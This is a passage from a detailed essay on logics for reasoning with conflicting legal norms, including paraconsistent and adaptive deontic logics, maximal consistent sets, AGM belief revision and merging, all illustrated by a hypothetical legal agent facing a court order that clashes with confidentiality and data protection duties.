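In both cases the program also adjusts the rules that connect the systems. Each solution removes the conflict with as few edits as possible, but a small edit can have a large effect. If US law ranks higher, EU law stops protecting exactly those people whose data the NSA wants. If EU law ranks higher, the NSA gets no data until it can guarantee protection, however urgent its investigation. The cost function counts these as the same kind of change, and the user makes the real decision by choosing which law ranks higher.

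Even with a ranking, the search can be long. For rules that derive one event from another, Li gives an upper limit on the number of candidates:

a × e × (2f)^(d−1) × 2^(mn)

Here a is the number of events a rule can produce, e the number of all events, f the number of facts, d the number of conditions, and m and n the numbers of variables in the rule's conclusion and in its conditions. If a rule can produce 10 of the 20 events, and there are 15 facts, three conditions, and one variable each in the conclusion and the conditions, the limit is 360,000. A fourth condition raises it to 10.8 million. A few simplified rules from three sources are easy to compute, but a complete privacy statute has many more facts and much longer rules.

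Li evaluates the method by this kind of analysis and by proofs, not by its accuracy on a set of cases. For a given series of events, the program is certain to remove the conflicts it is given. It can also generate and check every possible series up to a chosen length, but a longer series might still contain a conflict. Both cross-border studies started from a dispute the researchers already knew about. The studies do not show how many unknown conflicts the program would find in two full statutes, or how many of its reports a lawyer would dismiss.

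Automatic revision makes more sense when one body has authority over the other. In *A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013), a university has to change its studentship programme because the government has introduced new immigration regulations. The programmer does not decide that the regulations outrank the university's rules, and the university can adopt the proposed edit the same day. But both sets of rules belong to one country's legal system, so this success does not carry over to disputes between countries.

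In the records case, if the encoder treated "produce the record unredacted" as one act, the program would report a strong conflict between the court order and each of the other two norms, but nothing about the log. If the court ranked above the profession, the program might add "unless a court orders disclosure" to the confidentiality duty. Some professional codes already contain that exception. If the firm's code did not, neither the agent nor the firm could add it, and lawyers who followed the program's edited version would still breach the real one. The firm could propose the change to the professional body that writes the code, but the court's deadline would probably pass before the body replied.

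## Drawing conclusions while the contradiction stays

An agent usually has to act before anyone changes the rules, so it has to reason from a database that contains conflicting norms and sometimes contradictory claims about the facts. Two families of methods make this possible. One replaces classical logic with a paraconsistent logic, and the other applies classical logic only to consistent parts of the database.

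### Four truth values

Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed a logic with four truth values. Belnap had in mind a computer that answers questions from several sources, any of which might be wrong. A statement's value depends on whether the sources have only asserted it (T), only denied it (F), done both (B) or done neither (N). If one clerk reports that a court order is in force and another reports that it has lapsed, "the order is in force" has the value B. If no file mentions the client's age, "the client is a minor" has the value N.

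The computer tests for truth and falsity separately, so a statement can pass both tests (B) or neither (N). "p and q" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false. "p or q" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false. "Not" swaps true and false, so it leaves B and N unchanged.

| p | ¬p | p ∧ q if q is T | if q is F | if q is N | if q is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
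| T | F | T | F | N | B |
| F | T | F | F | F | F |
| N | N | N | F | N | F |
| B | B | B | F | F | B |

| p | p ∨ q if q is T | if q is F | if q is N | if q is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| F | T | F | N | B |
| N | T | N | N | T |
| B | T | B | T | B |

The odd entries combine N and B. If no source has mentioned p (N) and the sources disagree about q (B), "p and q" is simply false, because at least one source has denied q and none has asserted p.

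TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a reference page for people who build theorem provers, uses T and B as the "designated" values, the ones that count as true. A conclusion follows if it is designated whenever all the premises are. Explosion fails because p can be B while q is F. In that case p and ¬p are both designated and q is not, so q does not follow from them.

The same values show which step of the explosion proof fails. "p or q" is B, so the step from p to "p or q" is still valid. The step from "p or q" and "not p" to q is invalid, because both premises are designated and q is false. In classical logic, "not p" rules out p, so q must be true. Here p can be both true and false, so p alone may make "p or q" true even when "not p" is also true.

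Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP, uses the same tables without N, so every statement is true, false or both, and "the record is sealed or it is not" always comes out true. LP has the same logical truths as classical logic, whereas the four-valued logic has none, because every statement could be N. The fourth value still seems worth having for a database, because it distinguishes a statement that a source doesn't mention from one that it denies.

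Neither logic can apply a rulebook's if-then rules as it stands. If "if p then q" is short for "not p or q", a program cannot infer q from p and "if p then q", because that step is invalid in both logics. Users of LP therefore usually add a stronger conditional. According to TPTP's page, the four-valued logic has no conditional of its own and is "not very useful", at least to the "undead in logic".

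### A duty that goes missing

Beirlaen and Straßer (2012), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic*, build a logic of obligation on LP. In standard deontic logic, O p means that p is true in every situation where people do all that they ought to do. This logic lets a statement be both true and false (B) in such a situation. If the agent ought to produce the record and ought not to, "the agent produces the record" is B in all such situations, but "the agent deletes the log" can still be plainly false. Deontic explosion therefore fails, although the logic keeps both rules that caused it. The agent can still combine the two duties into O (p ∧ ¬p), but closure then leads only to what follows from p ∧ ¬p in LP, and deleting the log does not follow.

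The logic also covers conflicts between the duties of different people. In Sophocles' play, Antigone has a duty to bury her brother, while Creon has a duty to see that nobody does. Each could do their own duty if the other failed, but standard deontic logic treats the two duties as a contradiction. Two software agents have the same conflict if one has to preserve a file and the other has to erase it.

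The drawback appears in cases without any conflict. Suppose a court forbids the agent to tell the client about a request (O ¬t), and the firm's policy requires the agent to tell either the client or the supervising partner (O (t ∨ s)). The agent ought to tell the partner (O s), but this does not follow in this logic, because the logic leaves open that the agent both tells and does not tell the client. Beirlaen and Straßer accept that a logic this weak cannot account for everyday reasoning about norms.

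### Restoring the lost steps

Their remedy is an *adaptive* logic, which lets the agent use the classical steps until it finds a conflict that affects them. In the example, the weak logic does support the conclusion that either O s holds or it is permitted that the agent both tells and does not tell the client. The second alternative is written P (t ∧ ¬t), where P means "it is permitted that", and Beirlaen and Straßer call such formulas abnormalities. The agent assumes that the abnormality is false, concludes O s and records the assumption next to the conclusion.

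| Line | Formula | Where it comes from | Assumed false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O ¬t | the court | nothing |
| 2 | O (t ∨ s) | the firm's policy | nothing |
| 3 | O s | lines 1 and 2 | P (t ∧ ¬t) |
| 4 | P t | a later ruling | nothing |
| 5 | P (t ∧ ¬t) | lines 1 and 4 | nothing |

If the proof stops at line 3, the agent ought to tell the partner. If a later ruling permits the agent to tell the client, line 5 shows that the abnormality holds after all, so the agent withdraws line 3. When the premises contain no conflicts, the adaptive logic yields exactly the same conclusions as the full classical version.

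Sometimes the premises show that norms conflict but not which ones. Suppose an agent must notify the client or make an entry in a register, and must also notify the opposing party or make that entry. One ban forbids it to notify the client, and another forbids it to notify the opposing party. An ambiguous ruling then permits it to notify one of the two, without making clear which, so at least one ban conflicts with the ruling. Under a cautious strategy, *reliability*, the agent relies on neither ban and cannot conclude that it has to make the entry. Under a bolder one, *minimal abnormality*, it assumes no more conflicts than it must, so it doubts only one ban. Whichever ban that is, the other still rules out notifying one party, and the agent therefore has to make the entry. The bolder strategy seems right here, since making the entry and notifying nobody satisfies every duty.

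In the records case, the agent keeps all its premises, including the duty to keep the log, and can derive that production is in conflict. It cannot derive a duty to delete the log by the indirect route that got around simpler restrictions. O p still implies O (p ∨ d), where p is production and d is deleting the log, but deriving O d from that requires assuming that p is free of conflict. The agent also withdraws any duty to redact that depends on the court's demand for production, because deriving that duty requires the same assumption.

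*An Inconsistency-Adaptive Deontic Logic for Normative Conflicts* (Beirlaen, Straßer and Meheus, 2013) presents a related logic that tolerates even O p ∧ ¬O p (p is both obligatory and not obligatory), the kind of contradiction that arises when two clerks disagree about a single norm. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) starts from Goble's restricted closure rule, but users no longer have to add premises by hand to recover ordinary conclusions. *Two adaptive logics of norm-propositions* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2013) covers statements about norms and allows for gaps in a body of rules as well as conflicts.

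An unfinished proof is hard to rely on because the agent may withdraw a line, restore it after learning more about where the conflict is, and then withdraw it again. In Beirlaen and Straßer's logic, a conclusion is final only if every extension of the proof that leads to its withdrawal has a further extension that restores it. An agent with a deadline may have to act on a line that has not passed this test.

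### Tolerating a conflict does not settle it

The agent still has both O p and O ¬p. The value B records that sources disagree, but someone has to add a rule about how to act when they do. Glavaničová and Pascucci compare rival verdicts on Antigone's burial, which show how open that choice is.

Peterson reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Suppose a firm's rules require disclosure when a court orders it, forbid disclosure when a record is confidential, and require the agent to seek a protective order when both conditions hold. In Peterson's logic, a proof can use each premise only once. The agent can use the premise "a court has ordered disclosure and the record is confidential" to derive either a contradiction or the duty to seek a protective order. The second use is obviously better, but nothing in the logic favours it.

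Peterson's logic also stops an agent from applying a conditional duty when the facts go beyond the duty's condition, since an extra fact might create an exception. This is sensible if the extra fact is a pedestrian in the road, but an irrelevant fact also blocks the duty, even when nobody disputes the norm. For example, an agent with a duty to keep a log whenever a court makes an order could not conclude that it ought to keep the log if it knew both that there was an order and that it was raining.

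### Consistent sets of norms

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took the other approach in 1973. On his account, roughly, an action is obligatory if it follows from some set of imperatives that the agent can obey together. Smith ought to perform alternative service, because "fight or serve" and "do not fight" are compatible and together imply it. When two imperatives conflict, each still creates an obligation, but there is no obligation to do both. John Horty later showed how to express this account in default logic, a theory of rules that apply unless something blocks them.

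The standard way to make this precise is with *maximal consistent sets*. A set of norms is maximal consistent if the agent can obey all of them together, but adding any of the remaining norms would make that impossible. In the records case, let u now stand for the court's demand to produce the record unredacted, e for the data protection rule, b for the confidentiality duty and l for the duty, shared by all three contexts, to keep the log. The two maximal consistent sets are {u, l} and {e, b, l}. Each is what remains after one of the minimal repairs found by diagnosis in the multi-context version.

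| What the agent might conclude | Follows from {u, l}? | Follows from {e, b, l}? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the log | Yes | Yes |
| Produce the record | Yes | No |
| Withhold the record | No | Yes |
| Do not send a redacted copy | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the log | No | No |

A credulous reasoner accepts every conclusion with a "yes" in either column, while a sceptical one requires a "yes" in both. Horty described both policies. The sceptic can conclude that the log is safe and also that sending a redacted copy is ruled out, since the court wants an unredacted record and the profession wants no record sent. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two twins but not both. On the credulous policy, the rescuer ought to save the first twin and ought to save the second. On the sceptical policy, the rescuer's only duty is to save one or the other, which the rescuer can do.

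The ban on a redacted copy depends on how the norms are entered. As with bridge rules, entering the court's demands separately makes a redacted copy a third option, so the sceptic then has no duty to withhold one.

The number of sets, like the number of possible repairs, can become unmanageably large. Twenty unrelated conflicts, each between two norms, give more than a million sets, although a duty that no other norm opposes belongs to every set.

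### Constraints in input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre applied the same idea to conditional norms in 2001. In their input/output logic, the facts are the input, and the output is everything the norms make obligatory given those facts. To handle conflicts, a program looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with a chosen list of constraints. It then accepts either what all these outputs share or, less cautiously, everything that appears in at least one of them. If the list is empty, each output only has to be consistent with itself.

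The party guest from the discussion of ranking is told to drive to the party, to have a drink there and not to drive after drinking. If one norm's output can trigger another, the duty to drink activates the mother's instruction not to drive. Any two of the instructions then produce a consistent output, but all three together do not. This gives three largest consistent sets, one for each pair of instructions. In one of them the guest drives sober, the sensible option that neither way of ranking arguments selected. The method includes this option but does not prefer it to the other two.

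A designer can also use the facts as constraints. Suppose the court's deadline has passed and the agent has withheld the record. Any set of norms that requires the agent to produce the record by the deadline contradicts the facts, so the program leaves the court order out. A norm such as "if you have withheld the record, explain yourself to the court" stays in, and the agent learns that it now ought to explain itself. However, the output no longer shows that the agent broke the order. To show the breach, the program has to apply the norms a second time without the facts as constraints and compare the result with what happened.

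### Answers from an inconsistent database

Database researchers have a method that closely resembles the sceptical policy. In 1999 Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki defined a *repair* as a consistent database that differs as little as possible from the inconsistent one. A *consistent answer* is an answer that is correct in every repair. The program can leave the database unchanged, because it uses the repairs only to decide which answers are safe.

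Suppose one clerk has entered 3 March as the deadline in a court order and another has entered 5 March, but each order can have only one deadline. Removing either entry resolves the contradiction, so there are two possible repairs. The date differs between them, so "When is the deadline?" has no consistent answer, but an agent can still conclude that the deadline is in the first week of March, because that is true in both. If it acts by 3 March, it meets the deadline in either repair.

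A more cautious policy, which ontology researchers introduced later, uses only the entries that all the repairs share. It is much faster to compute for some common ontology languages. Here it would discard both dates and leave the agent unaware of any deadline. In the records case, the two maximal consistent sets share only the duty to keep the log, so the agent would keep the log but could no longer conclude that it must not send a redacted copy.

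The words "diagnosis" and "repair" suit a clerk's mistake better than a clash between two valid norms. An agent could reasonably use consistent answers for facts and for reports about which norms are in force, then treat any remaining conflict as one between real norms.

### Measuring the conflict

In classical logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if adding its denial makes them inconsistent. That test is useless when the premises are already inconsistent. *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures* (Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) refines the test by measuring how much conflict a normative system contains, so that whether a conclusion follows can depend on how adding its denial changes that amount.

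One simple measure of conflict is the smallest number of norms that someone would have to remove to make the rest compatible. A duty follows if adding its opposite raises that number. In the records case the number is one, since removing the court order is enough. Adding "do not keep the log" raises it to two, so a duty to keep the log follows. Adding "do not produce the record" leaves it at one, so no duty to produce the record follows. But adding "produce the record" raises it to two, so a duty to withhold the record follows. The agent gets a decision, but only because the one court order conflicts with two other norms. Counting bridge rules favoured withholding for the same poor reason. A different measure could give a different result, so whoever picks the measure needs a legal argument for it.

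### Proofs that carry their own conditions

The methods based on maximal sets require a program to check the whole rulebook before it can accept any conclusion. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) instead attaches the necessary checks to each line of a proof. A *sequent* is a line stating that certain conclusions follow from certain premises. A *controlled sequent* also lists what the premises must imply and what they must not imply.

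Piazza and Sabatini give the example of the Jewish rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small boxes containing verses of scripture, unless it is night. The first list contains the conditions that must hold, "he is praying" and "he is male", and the second contains the condition that must not hold, "it is night". They call a derivation a *paraproof* if it follows all the rules but breaks a condition on one of its lists, and its conclusion does not count.

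The same lists can govern assumptions about facts. Suppose that, by default, Mary has a job if she is an adult, and that anyone with a job ought to fill in a tax form. The first rule's second list includes being a university student. If the program's only fact about Mary is that she is an adult, it can prove that she ought to fill in the form. Adding the fact that she is a student turns the same derivation into a paraproof. A legal agent could use such a rule to presume that a client is an adult until a file shows otherwise.

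Conflicting duties work in a similar way. In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro ought to prosecute his father for murder and ought not to dishonour him, but prosecuting him would dishonour him. Each duty has a proof, while the combined duty to do both has only a paraproof. In the records case, there is a proof that the agent ought to produce the record and another that it ought to withhold it, but no proof that it ought to do both or to delete the log. The agent could show a lawyer both proofs, with the lists of what each depends on.

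This method is credulous. Piazza and Sabatini prove that an obligation has a proof exactly when it belongs to at least one of the largest acceptable sets of obligations. They argue that a sceptical agent would discard workable obligations too early, which may be true for an agent that has to act. But an agent that stopped at the first proof it found might disclose a confidential record without noticing that there was also a proof against disclosing it.

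Piazza and Sabatini give each norm its own list of constraints, whereas Makinson and van der Torre use one fixed list for all norms. Separate lists help with violations. Piazza and Sabatini give a ban on double-parking an empty list, so it remains in force after someone double-parks, and the program can derive the fine from the ban and the breach. In another example, a manager ought to review a budget and submit it, but ought not to submit it if she has not reviewed it. Here they require duties to be compatible with the facts, so that the program does not derive both a duty to review the budget and a duty not to submit it. A firm could give a court order an empty list and require practical instructions to be compatible with the facts.

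Adding a norm to this system never removes a conclusion that the agent could already prove, so exceptions require more work from the designer. If the profession adopted an exception for court orders, for example, the designer would also have to add it to the old confidentiality rule's lists, or the agent could still prove the old duty. When norms are ranked, a new and stronger norm can defeat an old conclusion, but Piazza and Sabatini leave rankings to future work. They support the method with theorems and fifteen worked examples, each far smaller than a statute.

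### Chunk and permeate

*Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (Brown and Priest, 2004) starts with a case in which people reasoned successfully from inconsistent assumptions. To find the slope of the curve x², early users of calculus took a tiny change in x, dx, and calculated ((x + dx)² − x²) / dx. This simplifies to 2x + dx if dx is not zero, since division by zero is undefined. They then dropped dx as if it were zero and got the correct answer, 2x.

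Brown and Priest divide the assumptions into *chunks*. In one chunk dx is not zero, and in the other it is zero. Only a limited kind of statement, such as the formula for the slope, may *permeate* from the first chunk to the second. The statement "dx is not zero" may not, so the two assumptions are never in the same chunk. In general, a user specifies the chunks, the statements that may pass between each pair of them, and the chunk that supplies the final answers. The program reasons classically inside each chunk, passes the permitted statements between chunks, and repeats. The paper includes results about when the chunks stay consistent.

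Priest applied the method to law in *Where Laws Conflict* (2017). Law might suit the method because a court can use one result from another body of law without adopting the rest. In Dung and Sartor's example, the Bologna court takes only the answer, €20,000, from British contract law.

In the records case, the court order goes in one chunk, the data protection rule and the confidentiality duty in a second, and the agent's decision in a third. The result depends on what may pass between the chunks.

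| What may pass to the decision chunk | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|
| Only duties about the log | Keep the log; nothing about the record |
| Everything from the court's chunk, and duties about the log from the other | Produce the record unredacted and keep the log |
| The court's demand for production, the data protection rule and duties about the log | Produce a redacted copy and keep the log |
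| Everything | A contradiction, and so any conclusion at all |

In the third row, every chunk is consistent and the reasoning is classical throughout, but the agent still sends a redacted copy that breaches both the court order and the confidentiality duty. Keeping a chunk consistent guarantees only that it will not explode. Like the choice of lifting rules, the choice of what may permeate needs a legal justification, which the method cannot provide.

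In the calculus, the user can check the choice of which statements to let through, because 2x is known to be the right slope, but nobody has such a check for a new conflict between laws. An adaptive version of the method makes part of the choice easier by letting statements pass on the assumption that they cause no contradiction. In the records case, it would automatically carry over the duty to keep the log and leave the question of production for someone to decide.

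### Whether the law contains true contradictions

None of these methods requires anyone to believe a contradiction. A programmer can use four truth values only because clerks make mistakes. Priest goes further and defends *dialetheism*, the view that some contradictions are true. His book *In Contradiction* includes conflicting laws among its examples. In one, a constitution states that no woman has the right to vote and that every property holder does. The drafters assumed that women would not own property. When a woman later does, one clause gives her the right to vote and the other denies it.

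This has the form v ∧ ¬v, which is a strict contradiction, unlike O p ∧ O ¬p. Priest accepts that norms can conflict but, as Beirlaen and Straßer report, does not accept that two conflicting obligations imply a strict contradiction. So even on Priest's view, the records case would not be a true contradiction. Beirlaen and Straßer's own logic does have that implication, and they show which two rules to drop to avoid it.

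Indexing does not remove the contradiction about the vote, because both clauses belong to the same document. Ranking may not help either, since the clauses have the same date and authority, and neither is a special case of the other.

*Normative Conflict in Legal Systems* argues that legal systems can contain genuine conflicts, and rejects the idea that interpretation should aim for consistency. Some legal theorists disagree on one or both points, and on their view one of the clauses must give way once someone reads the constitution correctly. The paper traces the traditional account of conflict to a misuse of the logic of true and false statements. It proposes instead that norms conflict whenever they cannot all function properly together. This test covers more than obligations. If one rule made a will with two witnesses valid and another made it void, the rules would conflict even though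 neither orders anybody to do anything. Accepting that the rules conflict does not require accepting that the will is both valid and not valid.

Another reply is that the law has not settled the woman's position until a court rules. In Belnap's terms, "she has the right to vote" would then be N, not B. But N applies when a constitution doesn't cover a case, and two provisions of this constitution cover hers.

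A critic could also say that the constitution contains contradictory claims without making them true, as a novel can. Priest's side can fairly reply that legal rights are unlike the events in a novel. A person has a right to vote because the law grants it, so stating something in law does much to make it true. The critic can respond that a judge who hears the woman's case will decide either that she may vote or that she may not, and will usually present the decision as what the constitution meant all along. That practice is evidence against a true contradiction after the judgment, but it is weaker evidence about the years before, when officials had two valid clauses and no ruling.

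Whichever side is right, the official at the polling station has to give the woman a ballot paper or refuse, and calling the contradiction true does not help the official decide. The dispute matters more for what an agent does with the contradiction afterwards. If two clerks disagree about whether a court order has lapsed, the agent should keep checking until it can delete one of the entries. If the law really both grants and denies the right to vote, neither entry is mistaken, and the contradiction will stay in the database until a court or legislature removes it.

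## Revising the norms or the agent's beliefs about them

An agent can sometimes resolve a conflict by changing its database, but whether it should depends on how the conflict arose. Suppose the database lists a court order to produce a record, and a colleague then reports that the agent must not produce it. There are three possibilities:

- *The agent was wrong about a norm.* Someone misread the order, which actually forbids production. The entry was never true, so the agent should delete it and check whatever it did because of it.
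- *The norm has changed.* The court replaced the order yesterday. The entry was true until then, so the agent should add an end date and keep it.
- *Both norms are in force.* The colleague was describing the confidentiality duty. Both reports are accurate, and deleting either would make the database worse.

The standard theory of belief revision describes how to correct mistaken beliefs, and logicians have extended it to changes in the world and in the law. The theory gives poor results when an agent uses it to remove a conflict between two valid norms.

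### The AGM theory

The AGM theory of belief change grew partly out of a legal problem. A legislature may want to repeal a norm that no single statute contains but that follows from several together. It then has to repeal at least one of those statutes, and it may not have specified which. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson worked on changes to legal codes, including in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981), before they developed a general theory. They joined Peter Gärdenfors, who was studying changes of belief, and in 1985 the three published the theory that is named after their initials.

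The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the theory. An agent's beliefs form a set K that contains everything that follows from it. No real agent has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what the agent is committed to believing. Three operations change K:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and its consequences and removes nothing.
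- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other statements that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first gives up the denial of p, then adds p: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The theory does not determine exactly which statements to give up, but it requires every contraction to satisfy six postulates.

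| Postulate | What it requires when the agent gives up p |
|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | The result does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | The agent adds nothing |
| Vacuity | If K did not imply p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | Giving up a logically equivalent statement has the same effect |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything the agent lost |

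Revision also has a vacuity postulate, under which the agent just adds p if p is consistent with K. This gives the right result for two valid norms as long as the agent stores them as reports. O_u p and O_b ¬p are consistent, so an agent that learns of the confidentiality duty keeps its belief about the court order. If it stored the norms as O p and O ¬p and accepted axiom D, learning of the duty would make it delete that belief, even though the duty is not evidence that the order doesn't exist.

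Recovery is the most disputed postulate. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the reader's belief in both the son and the daughter, although the new source mentioned neither. Similarly, an agent might read a court order, discover that the document was forged, and stop believing that the court had made any order. If it later learned that the court had made some order, recovery could restore its belief in the forged terms.

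The success postulate for revision is also risky, because it requires the agent to accept whatever it is told. Anyone could make the agent stop believing that a court order is in force by emailing it that the court had withdrawn the order. In *credibility-limited* revision, the agent accepts only statements that it counts as credible. A law firm could have its agent count a statement about an order as credible only if it matched the court's register. In Makinson's *screened* revision, the agent instead protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them.

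### Removing an obligation that follows from others

*Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the legislature's problem with two rules: Brasília is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. Together they require the administration to be in Brasília. If a new rule requires it to be in Rio de Janeiro, the usual preference for later laws makes the new rule prevail but does not determine which of the old rules must be removed.

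| Old rules that remain | What follows |
|---|---|
| Brasília is the capital | The administration is outside the capital, which may still have a budget for housing it |
| The administration must be in the capital | No rule names the capital, but naming any city except Rio would bring back the conflict |
| Neither | The capital is undefined, and so is the effect of other rules that mention it |

AGM contraction can produce any of these outcomes. The agent first finds the *remainders*, the largest parts of the set that don't imply the unwanted statement. A selection function then picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps what they have in common. If we consider only the two old rules, each is a remainder by itself. The agent keeps one rule if the function picks one remainder, and neither if it picks both, because the two remainders have nothing in common.

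Gärdenfors proposed that an agent give up its least *entrenched* beliefs, meaning those least useful for inquiry. A scientist would therefore usually keep a law of nature and give up a single observation that conflicts with it. Usefulness for inquiry is a poor reason for keeping one statute over another, so a legal version of entrenchment must rank statutes by authority or purpose.

The same choice arises in the easier variant of the records case, where the duty to redact follows from the court's demand for the record and the data protection rule. Suppose a lawyer tells the agent that it need not redact. The agent could remove the duty by giving up either premise, but if it gives up the court's demand, it will also stop producing the record. The agent should ask the lawyer which premise is wrong.

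Maranhão and colleagues show that two codes with the same consequences can differ after the same amendment because of how their rules are written. For example, two firms' policies might both tell staff to seal minors' records and define a minor as anyone under 18. One policy also says, redundantly, that staff must seal the records of anyone under 18. If both firms lower the age in the definition to 16, only that policy still clearly covers a 17-year-old.

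Both policies start with the same consequences, so a closed set K cannot represent this difference. A *belief base* can represent it because it contains only the statements someone has entered. Bases also suit law better because contraction on a base does not have to satisfy recovery, so a forged order need not return, and because a base remains usable when it contains a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent closed set contains every statement. An agent with a base can enter a doubtful report, notice that it contradicts another and decide later which to remove.

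### When the norm has changed

An agent revises its beliefs when it learns information it had been missing, and *updates* them when it learns that something has changed. The same statement can lead to different conclusions in the two cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, it can conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it that a person has since put a book there, it can't draw that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there all along.

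Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each statement to show the difference between revision and updating. The original information is about time t₁. Revision adds "there is a book at t₁", which rules out the magazine, while updating adds "there is a book at t₂", which leaves the magazine possible. A legal agent should likewise distinguish "the order was in force on 1 March" from "the court reinstated the order on 1 April", because they have different consequences for the agent's actions in March.

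Updating is not enough for law, because a legal change can also alter a norm's past effects. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo distinguish two ways of removing a norm. *Annulment* removes the norm and all its effects, including past ones. *Abrogation*, or repeal, normally prevents new effects but leaves at least some earlier ones in place.

In their example, a 2006 norm classifies anyone who earns less than €5,000 a year as needy, and another lets needy people live in council housing for free. In 2007 the law lowers the limit to €3,000 and also gives needy people medical aid. If the legislature annuls the €5,000 norm, someone who earns €4,000 loses the right to free housing. If it repeals the norm, jurists may argue that this person keeps the housing but cannot use the old classification to claim medical aid. A program therefore has to track whether the norm survives and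 which of its effects do.

In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the US Supreme Court explained that punishment for criminal contempt may stand even if a court later sets aside the disobeyed order, but a civil remedy for the other party does not survive. If the agent withholds the record in breach of an order and an appeals court later cancels that order, the agent should therefore keep its note of the breach.

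Governatori and Rotolo tried to adapt AGM to defeasible logic and found a contraction that satisfied all the AGM postulates but made no legal sense. Suppose people with high incomes must pay the top tax rate, and Nino has a high income. If the contraction removes "Nino has a high income", it still keeps the conclusion that the top rate applies, and it rebuilds the law from the remaining conclusions. The new law imposes the top rate on everyone, whatever they earn, even though only a fact about Nino was being corrected.

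They then tried changing the rules directly. Adding an exception that blocks a rule's conclusion removes the rule's effects, but the rule stays in the code. Deleting the rule works for annulment but can also remove past effects that a repeal should preserve. A program can add those effects back as separate rules, but this does not handle retroactive changes properly.

Their solution uses two timelines. One contains successive versions of the legal system, and each version has its own timeline of what was in force when. For example, the March version of a file may show that an order was in force in February, while the June version, after an annulment, shows that it was not. The agent needs the March version to explain why it acted and the June version to determine which consequences remain. The second part of their work, by Governatori and Rotolo, develops a defeasible logic with time for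 this purpose. Rotolo's *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010) later softened the negative verdict on belief revision by showing that, under some restrictions, changes to a base of rules can capture significant aspects of annulment and repeal.

Maranhão and colleagues think AGM is better for modelling a rule's *validity* (whether it belongs to the legal system), while methods like Governatori and Rotolo's are better for modelling its *efficacy* (whether it has effects). A rule can have one without the other. For example, a rental law may remain valid while an emergency decree suspends it, and a repealed law may still apply to events before the repeal.

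### Applying AGM to rules

*AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) applies AGM to the rules of input/output logic instead of to statements. This separates facts from norms, so correcting Nino's income would not change the tax code. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre found that results about belief bases generally carry over to rules, but results about AGM's closed sets are much harder to transfer.

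Recovery shows one reason for the difficulty. Suppose a firm must log every request. It must therefore log requests that come with a court order. If the firm gives up that narrower duty, it can no longer have the general one, but it can still have a duty to log requests that come without an order. Now suppose the narrower duty returns. Someone reasoning by cases would conclude that the firm must log every request, since each one comes either with an order or without one. The simplest input/output logics do not allow reasoning by cases, so the general duty does not come back and recovery fails.

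### Merging what several sources require

AGM revision gives new information priority over old. Merging treats several sources equally and produces a result as close as possible to all of them. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed a theory of merging under constraints, which are conditions the result must satisfy regardless of what the sources require.

One standard method counts changes. For each option, the program finds the smallest number of yes-or-no facts that would have to change to satisfy each source. It then adds up these numbers and picks the option with the lowest total. In the records case, the facts are whether the agent produces the record, whether it redacts the record, and whether it keeps the log. The table assumes it keeps the log.

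| What the agent does | Changes for court order (u) | Changes for data protection rule (e) | Changes for confidentiality duty (b) | Total | Total if u counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the record unredacted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Produces it redacted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Withholds it, unredacted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Withholds it, redacted | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

With one vote for each source, the agent withholds the record without redacting it. If the court's vote counts three times, the agent produces the record unredacted, because producing it has the lower total, 2 against 3. If the court's vote counts twice, producing and withholding tie at 2. Failing to keep the log would add at least 3 to any option's total, so the merged result keeps that duty.

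A constraint can change the result. For example, if a clerk has already sent the record to the court, the agent can no longer withhold it. If all votes count equally, producing the record with redaction and producing it without redaction then tie at 2.

Another method minimizes the largest number of changes any single source needs. In the original case, three options tie at 1, and the method eliminates only withholding a redacted record. Giving the court extra votes has no effect, because counting the same source more than once does not change the maximum. An agent using this method would have to ask someone to choose among the three options.

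Counting sources is reasonable when they are independent witnesses to a fact. If three clerks have each checked a deadline and two agree, the agent has some reason to believe those two. But norms are not testimony about a single correct answer to what the agent should do. If the lawyer is also licensed in a second state with the same confidentiality rule, counting sources gives the duty another vote, even though the client has no more secrets to protect. A legislature could likewise gain influence over the agent by passing the same rule in three statutes.

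Voting makes more sense when the sources have agreed to accept the result, as partners in a firm might agree to vote on its gift policy. Courts and regulators have made no such agreement. Giving some sources more votes does not solve this problem, because whoever gives the court three votes instead of one has decided what the agent will do.

### The agent cannot repeal a law that binds it

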